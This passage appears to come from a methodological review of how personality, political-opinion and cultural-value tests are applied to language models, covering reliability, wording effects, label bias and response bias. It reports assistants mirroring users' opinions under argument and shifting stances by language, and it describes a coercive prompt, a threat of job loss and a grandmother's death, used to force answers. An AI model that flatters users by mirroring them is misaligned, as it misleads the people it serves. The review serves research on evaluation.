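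The review also compared questions written by people with those written by the model in the same category. The two sets should give similar scores if they measure the same tendency, but the scores differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25 per cent of the human-written questions and 88 per cent of the model-written ones. An inverted answer key would turn a score of 12 per cent into 88, so that error alone could create a gap this large.

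Human-written questions weren't necessarily good either. An LLM judge gave them an average rating of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. When the reviewers had a newer model write questions on the same topics as the human ones, the gap in scores shrank to 2 or 3 percentage points. This suggests much of the original difference came from the older model's writing and choice of topics.

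The reviewers proposed a check they call limit testing. They told a model to give the most power-seeking answers it could, and then the least power-seeking ones. If the answer to a question stays the same under both instructions, the question can't reveal much about the model's tendencies, perhaps because it is unclear or because the model always refuses to answer it. They also scored questions higher for asking what a model would do in a realistic situation than for asking directly about its preferences.

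### Creating a population from one model

Serapio-García and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Cambridge and other institutions make the most thorough case for using personality questionnaires on language models. The peer-reviewed version of their study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025.

Psychologists test a questionnaire by giving it to many people and studying how their answers vary together. One model under fixed conditions is one respondent, so there is no variation to study. Serapio-García and colleagues created variation by changing the prompt. They combined each of 50 short self-descriptions from an existing collection of dialogues with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents. They gave every questionnaire to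 the same simulated respondents so that they could match each one's scores across questionnaires.

Each respondent answered 419 items, for a total of 523,750 per model. The IPIP-NEO was the main questionnaire, and the BFI provided a second measure of the same traits. The remaining items came from tests of emotion, aggression, values and creativity.

The 1,250 respondents are less varied than 1,250 people would be, because 25 of them share each self-description and differ only in the wording of the question. Serapio-García and colleagues say the variation wasn't random enough for a conventional factor analysis. Other researchers have looked for richer ways to create respondents. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025), for example, uses structured interviews about personality and reports that the simulated scores then vary more like people's scores.

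### Reliability

The study tested 18 models, six of them base models and twelve post-trained to follow instructions. Excluding OpenAI's models, whose sizes the company doesn't publish, they ranged from 7 billion to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The newest was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

The researchers first checked whether items for the same trait went together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

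α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If respondents who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others, their total scores vary far more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is close to 0.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the items have equal variances and an average correlation of only .10, a four-item scale has an alpha of .31 and a 60-item scale has an alpha of .87. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, so GPT-4o's alphas, between .95 and .97, correspond to an average correlation of about .24 to .35 between items.

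Serapio-García and colleagues required at least .70 on alpha and on two other measures of reliability. All the larger post-trained models passed. Flan-PaLM 540B, a post-trained version of PaLM, had alphas of .95 to .98, while those of the base model PaLM 62B ranged from −.55 to .67. A negative alpha can arise when a respondent gives similar ratings to ordinary and reverse-keyed items, as a model might if it ignored their content. PaLM 62B still scored nearly 1, the maximum, on one of the other measures, McDonald's omega, so relying on a single statistic can mislead.

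### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

To test convergent validity, the researchers correlated each IPIP-NEO trait with the same trait on the BFI. To test discriminant validity, they checked that these correlations exceeded those between different traits by at least .40 on average. The table shows the averages for some of the models.

| Model | Type | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
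|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Post-trained | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Post-trained | .87 | .46 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Post-trained | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | .00 | .03 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Post-trained | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Post-trained | .28 | .20 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Post-trained | .84 | .55 | .28 |
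| GPT-4o | Post-trained | .90 | .42 | .48 |

Post-training made the biggest difference. The average correlation between the two measures of the same trait was at most .05 for every base model, and above or close to .80 for most post-trained models. Larger post-trained models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Seven of the 18 models reached the .40 difference, although two of them, Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, are just below it in the paper's summary of results.

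The correlations between different traits are high even for the best models, averaging .42 for GPT-4o, whereas the Big Five are only weakly related in people. This suggests that something besides the five traits affected GPT-4o's answers, perhaps a tendency to describe some respondents favourably on every trait.

A score has criterion validity if it relates to other measures as theory predicts. Conscientious people, for instance, tend to value achievement, conformity and security. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with its scores for these three values at .74, .73 and .59. In most of the larger post-trained models, agreeableness was also linked to low aggression, and neuroticism to negative emotion, as they are in humans.

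This evidence would be stronger if the criteria were records of behaviour. Instead, for each of 50 self-descriptions, the same model filled in every questionnaire with that description in its prompt. One description mentions depression and anxiety. A model that takes it into account should report high neuroticism on both personality tests and a lot of negative emotion on a third test. That would show only that the model has learned which traits and emotions go together in people.

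### Shaping traits with a prompt

The second part of the study tested whether prompts could set a trait to a chosen level. The researchers assembled 104 adjectives that describe the high or low end of a trait, such as "talkative" and "silent", and combined them with words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to make nine levels. A prompt for slightly low extraversion would describe someone as "a bit introverted" and "a bit silent". Each model completed the IPIP-NEO 2,250 times, once for each combination of five traits, nine levels and 50 self-descriptions.

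The scores followed the prompts closely. In 11 of the 12 models in this experiment, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least .80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score went from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, almost the full range of the scale. Its scores moved by an average of 3.67 points across the five traits, compared with 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

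Setting all five traits at once was harder. The average range fell to 2.53 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.62 for Flan-PaLM 8B. Models also differ in how well they follow such prompts. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova prompted six models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku, with high and low versions of each trait and found that the models differed markedly in how they expressed the traits.

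As in the *MindShift* experiments, this evidence still consists only of questionnaire answers.

### Checking the scores against generated text

Serapio-García and colleagues therefore added a test that didn't use a questionnaire. They had the largest model from each of four families write social media updates with the same 2,250 prompts. A separate program, trained on people's updates, then estimated the writer's personality. Flan-PaLM 540B often used words such as "happy" and "relaxing" when the prompt called for extremely low neuroticism, and words such as "hate" and "depressed" when it called for extremely high neuroticism.

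The questionnaire scores and the estimates from the updates correlated at .67 on average. The researchers compare this with the .38 found in earlier research on people, and conclude that the questionnaire accurately predicts how a model expresses personality in its writing.

The comparison with people favours the models. The prompts pushed the models to both ends of every scale, while nobody had told the people to be extremely shy or extremely outgoing, and a wider range of scores tends to produce higher correlations. The questionnaire and the updates also shared a prompt. Across the four models, the requested level correlated at about .95 with the questionnaire score and .77 with the estimate from the updates. If the prompt were the only link between the two, they should correlate at roughly .95 × .77 = .73. The observed correlation of .67 is no higher than a shared prompt could explain,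 although the calculation is rough, partly because the .67 also includes prompts that targeted other traits. A researcher who knew the prompt might learn little more about the updates from the questionnaire.

The test does show that a prompt affects more than ratings. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), found that prompting models to be less conscientious also lowered their scores on tests of safety and ability.

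### Prompted traits and default traits

The study shows that some post-trained models, given a description of a person, can express the matching traits consistently across two personality questionnaires, related tests and short pieces of writing, but not that a model has those traits when the prompt contains no such description.

The statistics can't settle that question because they depend on differences between the simulated respondents. A model with no personality of its own would do extremely well if it played each of the 50 characters faithfully on every test. But a model with a very strong personality could fail. If it rated itself as highly conscientious whatever the self-description said, its scores would hardly vary, and researchers couldn't calculate a meaningful alpha or correlation. This happened on a small scale in the study, where one model gave the same rating to two of the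 items in all 1,250 cases, and the researchers had to remove those items to calculate its reliability.

Evidence of a default trait would have to come from differences between models under the same neutral conditions. The study comes closest to this when it compares average scores. The post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher than their base versions on the four traits that people usually find desirable, and lower on neuroticism. Post-training may have changed how the models tend to act, or it may only have taught them to give more flattering answers. Gregory Serapio-García, the lead author, similarly says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

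## Do the answers survive a change of wording, order or format?

If a questionnaire score reflects a trait, it should hardly change when the researcher reverses the order of the answer options or replaces the word "opinion" with "view". Some answers will change even when the prompt stays the same, because sampling is random. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured this baseline for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which answered survey questions in the role of many people. When the researchers sent the same prompt again, 29.5 per cent of the pairs of answers differed. A rewording that seemed to change 30 per cent of this model's answers might therefore have had no effect.

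### A preference for the letter A

Suppose a model picks the option labelled "A" 70 per cent of the time, regardless of the option's content. A researcher asks whether the city should build more cycle lanes, with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". The model answers yes 70 per cent of the time, so it appears to favour the lanes. If the researcher swaps the options, the model answers yes only 30 per cent of the time and appears to oppose them. The average over both orders is 50 per cent, which correctly shows that the model has no leaning.

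Averaging also helps when a model has a real leaning. If another model is 90 per cent in favour in one order and 50 per cent in the other, the average is 70 per cent. Assuming the label bias adds to the leaning in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other, the bias is half the gap, or 20 points. A question with five options has 120 possible orders, so researchers often average over a sample of them.

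Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied this correction to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and read the probability of each answer letter. They measured how evenly a model spread its probability using normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even spread and 0 when one answer gets all the probability. A 90–10 split between two answers gives about 0.47.

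In the census data, people's answers about their sex split almost evenly, while most people answered "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Yet each base model's answers to these two questions had similar entropy. All the models favoured "A", even when the researchers moved it elsewhere in the list, so the letter itself affected their answers, not only its position.

When averaged over orders, the base models' answers were close to an even spread on every question, regardless of model size. Most of the apparent differences between these models came from label and order bias. The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4's answers resembled the census most, but they were closer to it than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

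These results cast doubt on claims about whose opinions a model represents. An earlier study had found that base models were most aligned with Americans who were moderate, low-income, Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, in the polls used for that study, these groups' answers were spread most evenly over the options. A model that spread its probability evenly would therefore match them best without representing anyone's opinions. This finding applies to the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters, and what a chatbot writes in its own words may differ.

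### People are sensitive to wording too

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question affect people's answers. People respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow", for example, and in written surveys they tend to favour options near the top of the list. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react to such changes as people do. They built 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, and collected 50 answers to each question from each of nine models based on Llama 2 or GPT-3.5.

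The alterations covered five effects known to occur in people, including the two above and the tendency to agree with statements. As a control, the researchers made three changes that don't affect people's answers: typing errors, swapped letters, and words with scrambled middle letters.

No model reproduced all five human effects, and every model reacted significantly to at least some of the harmless changes. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than their base versions to the changes that affect people, but more to the spelling errors. When an error significantly affected both versions, its effect was on average 81 per cent larger in the chat version.

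People with firm opinions are less affected by wording, but the models were no more likely to change their answers when they had been uncertain to begin with. People are sensitive to wording too, so that sensitivity alone doesn't set models apart. However, survey researchers designed their standard precautions around human habits, so those precautions may miss the changes that affect a model.

### The Political Compass Test

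The most detailed demonstration involves the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve studies that gave the test to language models. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

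Röttger and colleagues first removed that instruction and kept the four options. They tested ten models at a temperature of zero, so random sampling could not explain the results. Two versions of Mistral 7B gave usable answers to 75.8 and 71.0 per cent of the propositions, and every other model did so for fewer than half. Three of the four GPT models gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 were refusals to answer. A balanced reply is a reasonable response to a question about taxing the rich, but the test cannot record it.

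The researchers then tried four ways of forcing a choice, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no usable answers, while the GPT-3.5 models answered at least 80.6 per cent of the propositions. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned a lost job, so whether they could be scored depended on the wording.

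For the next test, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view on the following proposition?", and tried them on the two most compliant models. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but their scores varied widely within it. On the two axes, which run from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 and −1.9 when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. For both models, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in the test website's 2020 placements.

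Rewording the question reversed some answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

Finally, the researchers asked the two models to take a clear stance on each proposition in a blog post, opinion piece or other text. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes were from left to right. Different writing tasks also produced opposite stances on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

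The two models could thus still be broadly described as left-libertarian after rewording, but their exact positions changed, and the open format shifted their answers in a consistent direction. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting tested, as in "in short essays about tax, this model usually argues for lower rates".

### Cultural values

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined the similar practice of using surveys to judge which culture's values a model shares. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and asked whether the results were stable, whether values on some issues predicted values on others, and whether a prompt could make a model answer like people from a particular country.

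One study tested stability with 180 questions from international opinion surveys. It reversed the answer scale, and separately changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the answer. These changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of average answers across the 15 countries studied, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated 600 pairs of these letters, covering six cultural dimensions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the ratings on five of the six dimensions, but the effects were small. Asking for reasons before the rating affected three dimensions, and so did presenting the model as a hiring manager,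 a job applicant or a career coach. Some of these effects were much larger. The indirect test was therefore also sensitive to how the question was asked, although a job applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably prefer different letters.

To test whether answers on some issues predict answers on others, the researchers had the models answer a 24-question values survey as residents of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then tried to reproduce those groups using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem lies with narrow surveys in general rather than with language models in particular.

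The models did worse than people on the third test. When prompted to answer as someone from a given country, they gave answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. The ratio fell to 1.94 when software optimised the prompt using examples of human answers. Part of the remaining gap may exist because national averages vary less than one respondent's choices.

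In one example from the same study, adding a neutral option changed the model's answers. Earlier researchers had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues compared a four-point scale, which forced a preference, with a five-point scale that included "no preference". GPT-4o ranked the countries on the four-point scale but chose "no preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale.

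They conclude that the ranking came largely from the format. A defender of forced choice could reply that a consistent way of breaking ties is still a fact about the model, and would matter if the model ever had to choose. The neutral answer could also be a phrase that post-training encourages. Both replies are plausible, but any description of the ranking as the model's view of what lives are worth should still mention that the format ruled out equality.

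### Personality scores and earlier conversation

The evidence on personality questionnaires is more mixed. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that scores varied a great deal, both when researchers repeated the test and when they reworded the items. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes other tests in which GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-7B were nearly as stable as people.

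A model's answers can also depend on what it has already said in the session. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models the role of a patient and had them complete a clinical questionnaire. Scores were very similar across separate conversations, and for 30 per cent of the combinations of item and condition, the answer was the same in all 50 runs. But the scores of four of the five models rose over nine neutral exchanges within one conversation. Repeating the questionnaire in fresh sessions would not have revealed this drift.

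*Stable Personas* (2026) found the opposite for self-reports. Its models' descriptions of their assigned characters barely changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns. But observers who rated the same conversations found that models with the most pronounced characters showed less of them over time. Their ratings of these models fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points on average, depending on the prompt format, while the self-reports rose by 0.2.

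### Which political stances hold?

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with more varied prompts in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. They asked nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, about 24 political issues. For each issue, they took the majority answer to three direct questions as the baseline, then changed the prompt in four ways. Two of the models couldn't answer the translated prompts, so the last row has fewer cases.

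| Change to the prompt | Cases in which the stance changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A short argument for the other side | 45 of 216 | 21% |
| Short arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17% |
| A reversed question | 27 of 216 | 13% |
| A local language instead of English | 30 of 126 | 24% |

In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same through every change. All nine models consistently answered that Palestinians are oppressed and that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. DeepSeek continued to support the Chinese government's position on Tibet and the South China Sea. Other stances were much less stable. GPT-5 answered that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, but reversed its answer after a brief counterargument. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when the question was in Greek, and with Türkiye when it was in Turkish.

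Some of these changes are not contradictions. A new argument is a legitimate reason to change an answer, and the two kinds of prompt that contained arguments account for 82 of the 139 changes. One of the reversed pairs was "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" and "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and a model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself. It is harder to justify different answers about the islands in Greek and in Turkish, because the language of the question doesn't change the facts about them.

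Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, studied longer exchanges. A language model played a user who was neutral, in favour or against, and talked to each of 13 assistants about 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. In one condition, the user repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion over five turns. In the other, the user argued about the topic without asking for an opinion. An LLM judge then classified the assistant's last reply. The researchers counted an assistant as mirroring the user on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the user in favour and the user against.

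The median assistant mirrored the user on 50 per cent of topics when the user asked for its opinion, and on 79 per cent when the user argued. When asked directly, nearly all the large models kept to the scientific consensus on the shape of the Earth, climate change, evolution and homeopathy, whichever side the user took. Most also consistently supported same-sex marriage, but almost all sided with the user on euthanasia, restrictions on online betting and veganism. When the user argued, many models also lost their consistent stances on abortion, gun access and the death penalty, and some even gave way on vaccines or evolution.

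The assistants differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to one side with all or most users on 55 per cent of topics in both conditions, while Llama 4 Maverick's figure fell from 21 to 3 per cent. Mistral Large 3 changed least between conditions, but only because it mirrored the user on most topics in both. Similar results in two formats are therefore not enough to show that a model has a stable opinion.

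The rise from 50 to 79 per cent may overstate the change. In the debates, Nogueira and colleagues had the judge look for signs that the assistant had conceded the user's arguments, but an assistant can concede a good argument without endorsing the user's conclusion.

### Multiple choice against social media replies

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,600 real posts by politicians from 23 countries. Each model answered five multiple-choice questions about a post, such as whether it agreed with the post or supported it. It also wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany the post. Another model classified the replies and comments as supportive, opposed, neutral or unsure.

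The researchers examined 2,000 cases from one model, Gemma 3 12B, in detail. In 1,460 of them, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. The written reply matched the majority answer in 59.8 per cent of those 1,460 cases. All three formats matched in 48.9 per cent of them, or about 36 per cent of the original 2,000.

To find out why formats disagreed, two people read 90 responses, three from each of 30 inconsistent cases. Of these, 22 expressed only weak agreement or disagreement, 10 missed the main point of the post, 9 cited a lack of information and 5 were refusals. The judge had misclassified 3. A model can therefore give a cautious reply and a firm multiple-choice answer while holding the same underlying stance, so the raw rate of disagreement overstates how often a model reverses its position.

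Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. The table shows how often the post-trained models gave consistent answers to the five multiple-choice questions.

| Model family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.4% (1B) | 36.9% (3B) | 62.0% (8B) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 22.6% (1.5B) | 40.5% (7B) | 46.5% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4% (1B) | 64.2% (4B) | 49.9% (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.8% (3B) | 70.8% (7B) | 54.5% (14B) |

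All of these models are small by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the largest models do better. Some stances did hold across formats. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model, consistently supported 42 per cent of the posts from the Russian opposition and consistently opposed 2 per cent. It consistently supported 4 per cent of the posts from Russia's ruling party and consistently opposed 17 per cent.

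### Prompts that already contain a stance

Asking for a piece of writing makes a test more realistic, but the request can still push the model towards an answer. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared requests made by inserting a topic into a fixed template, such as "What is your opinion on [topic]?", with varied requests that a language model wrote based on real users' messages. He produced 2,700 prompts of each kind on six topics, and human raters judged the model-written ones to be about as realistic as real messages.

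A panel of LLM judges then scored GPT 5.4 mini's replies from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. On climate change, replies to neutral requests for information averaged 1.63 points towards urgent action with the templates, but only 0.39 with the model-written prompts. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task with a neutral user, the averages were 0.48 points from neutral with the templates and 0.07 with the model-written prompts.

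Chalkidis traces much of the gap to the text inserted into the templates. A phrase such as "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" already implies that a response is needed. A researcher using only templates could have mistaken the effect of this phrase for the model's own leaning.

A similar problem may affect *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), which combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks before the Swedish election of 2026 and gave the prompts to six models. With neutral prompts, ChatGPT's texts, which were mostly balanced, took the same kind of stance in at least half of the tasks on 84 of the 107 issues, compared with only 49 for DeepSeek. No model mostly opposed any of the proposals.

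One of the neutral prompts asked for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a supportive answer. Results for two proposals on gender recognition suggest that this wording affected the answers. Grok 4.3 opposed a third legal gender (−0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2) and supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92), which is a coherent conservative position. The other five models on average supported both, at +0.83 and +0.79. Their texts may reflect a tendency to argue for whatever proposal is in the prompt more than any view about gender.

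### When a different answer is reasonable

A defender of these tests can reply that a good assistant should respond to context. It should consider a new argument, adapt an essay to its purpose, and perhaps answer a frightened patient differently from a medical student. People also adapt to context, and the summer-camp research on children's aggression showed that the way a person's behaviour varies between situations can be stable.

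This reply works for some changes but not others. A political question stays the same whether "Yes" is option A or B, and whether it asks for "thoughts" or a "view". When a change could matter, researchers can check whether its effect repeats. If a model consistently favours a policy in multiple-choice tests and opposes it in essays, that pattern describes the model better than an average of the two. If its answer varies unpredictably with the exact wording, there is no pattern to describe. Röttger and colleagues found that the same models showed a repeatable pattern on some propositions and unpredictable answers on others.

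### What averaging can repair

When wording has an unpredictable effect, the remedy is to use many wordings. Suppose that a model's average rating varies between wordings with a standard deviation of w, and that repeated answers to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of e. If a researcher uses m randomly chosen wordings and asks each one n times, the standard error of the overall average is

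√(w²/m + e²/(mn)).

Suppose a study collects 100 answers, with w = 0.6 and e = 0.8. Asking one wording 100 times gives a standard error of 0.61, asking ten wordings ten times each gives 0.21, and asking 100 wordings once each gives 0.10. Repeating a single wording cannot reduce the error below 0.6, however many answers are collected. Choosing the wordings in advance prevents researchers from picking the ones that give the result they want. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such choices before a study begins.

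Averaging over wordings can't remove a bias that they all share. Chalkidis used 50 templates for each combination of topic, task and user's stance, and the average was still wrong because the inserted phrases were biased in the same direction. Averaging also can't resolve a disagreement between formats. If a model agrees with a proposition in multiple-choice tests and argues against it in essays, more paraphrases of the multiple-choice question will only measure the multiple-choice answer more precisely.

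An average can also hide strong answers that cancel out, so researchers should report the spread too. But a small spread isn't always a good sign. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) points out that a model can appear very stable because it gives the same response to every question. Researchers can detect this with reverse-keyed items, but not by rewording a single item.

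## Do score differences between models reflect traits or habits of answering?

When two models get different scores for neuroticism, the higher-scoring one may describe itself as more anxious, or it may just tend to choose higher numbers. The second possibility is a response bias. The best-known kind is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, but a habit of disagreeing would affect scores just as much. Reverse-keyed items help tell a trait from a bias, because someone who agrees out of habit will agree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

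In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) turned this idea into a formula and applied it to 56 post-trained models. They concluded that most of the differences between the models' scores came from response bias.

### Separating the trait from the bias

In their formula, a respondent's rating of an item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

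- x is the rating the respondent gives, before any reversal.
- m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- k is +1 for an ordinary, forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item.
- θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale as the ratings.
- b is the respondent's bias. A positive b raises every rating and a negative b lowers every rating, whatever the item says.
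- ε (epsilon) is noise that differs from item to item and averages zero.

A respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias would rate "I worry about things" about 4 and "I keep my cool" about 2. A bias of 0.5 would raise these ratings to 4.5 and 2.5.

The noise largely cancels out over many items. The average forward rating F and the average reverse-keyed rating R are then

F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b.

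Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Here are two invented models on a 5-point scale.

| | Forward average | Reverse-keyed average, before reversal | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 + 2.4/2 = 4.2 | 6.0/2 − 3 = 0 |
| Model B | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0 |

The forward items alone can't distinguish these models. The reverse-keyed items show that A consistently describes itself as anxious, while B's anxiety level is close to the midpoint and it rates every item a full point too high.

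The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and the constant 2m has no effect on it. So

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, b − θ) = Var(b) − Var(θ),

because the two terms that combine θ with b cancel. If the respondents differ mainly in the trait, the covariance is negative: those with high forward averages have low reverse-keyed averages. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages are high for some respondents and low for others, and the covariance is positive.

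If the trait and the bias are also unrelated, the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between F and R. None of the variance comes from bias when ρ is −1, and all of it does when ρ is +1.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the models the 300-item IPIP-NEO, in which 40 to 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Ten of the models were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The other 46 were open-weight, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers presented each item in a separate session at temperature zero and counted each model as one respondent. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people.

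| Correlation between forward and reverse-keyed averages | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |
| All 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| 51 models, without those that gave one answer throughout | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |

The correlations have opposite signs in people and models for all five traits. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models.

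The bias share is still about 78 to 87 per cent without the five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. Misread negations don't explain the result either, although many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". When Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without negation, the correlations changed by at most .08.

Some models rated items too high and others too low, so the bias is not simply acquiescence. It isn't noise either, because a model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes the bias. They doubt post-training is the main explanation, since training a model to please its users should push ratings in one direction, but they didn't test any base models.

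### Do more capable models have less bias?

Among the open-weight models, the number of parameters made little difference to the size of the bias. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25, depending on the trait, and none was statistically significant.

The proprietary models had less bias than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion.

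That comparison somewhat understates the models' bias relative to people's. A good deal of noise inflates the estimate of each person's bias, while a model at a temperature of zero has no sampling noise. When Meyer and colleagues used the average person as the benchmark, which cancelled out the noise, both groups of models were more biased than people.

### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

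Many questionnaires have few reverse-keyed items or none. Meyer and colleagues coined the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias move the answer in opposite directions. It is zero if all the items are forward-keyed. A questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is called balanced.

Response orthogonality matters because researchers calculate reliability from the covariances between items. Under the model above, after the usual reversal of reverse-keyed ratings, the covariance of two items is Var(θ) + Var(b) if they have the same keying and Var(θ) − Var(b) if they have opposite keying. Bias therefore makes every pair of items on a forward-keyed questionnaire look more closely related, while on a balanced questionnaire its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, leaving the trait.

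Meyer and colleagues tested this with 29 measures: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of people's willingness to take risks. Some of the 24 were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between two gambles. A model may tend to choose one label regardless of the gamble, so the equivalent of reverse keying in these tasks is to make the risky gamble option A in some questions and option B in others.

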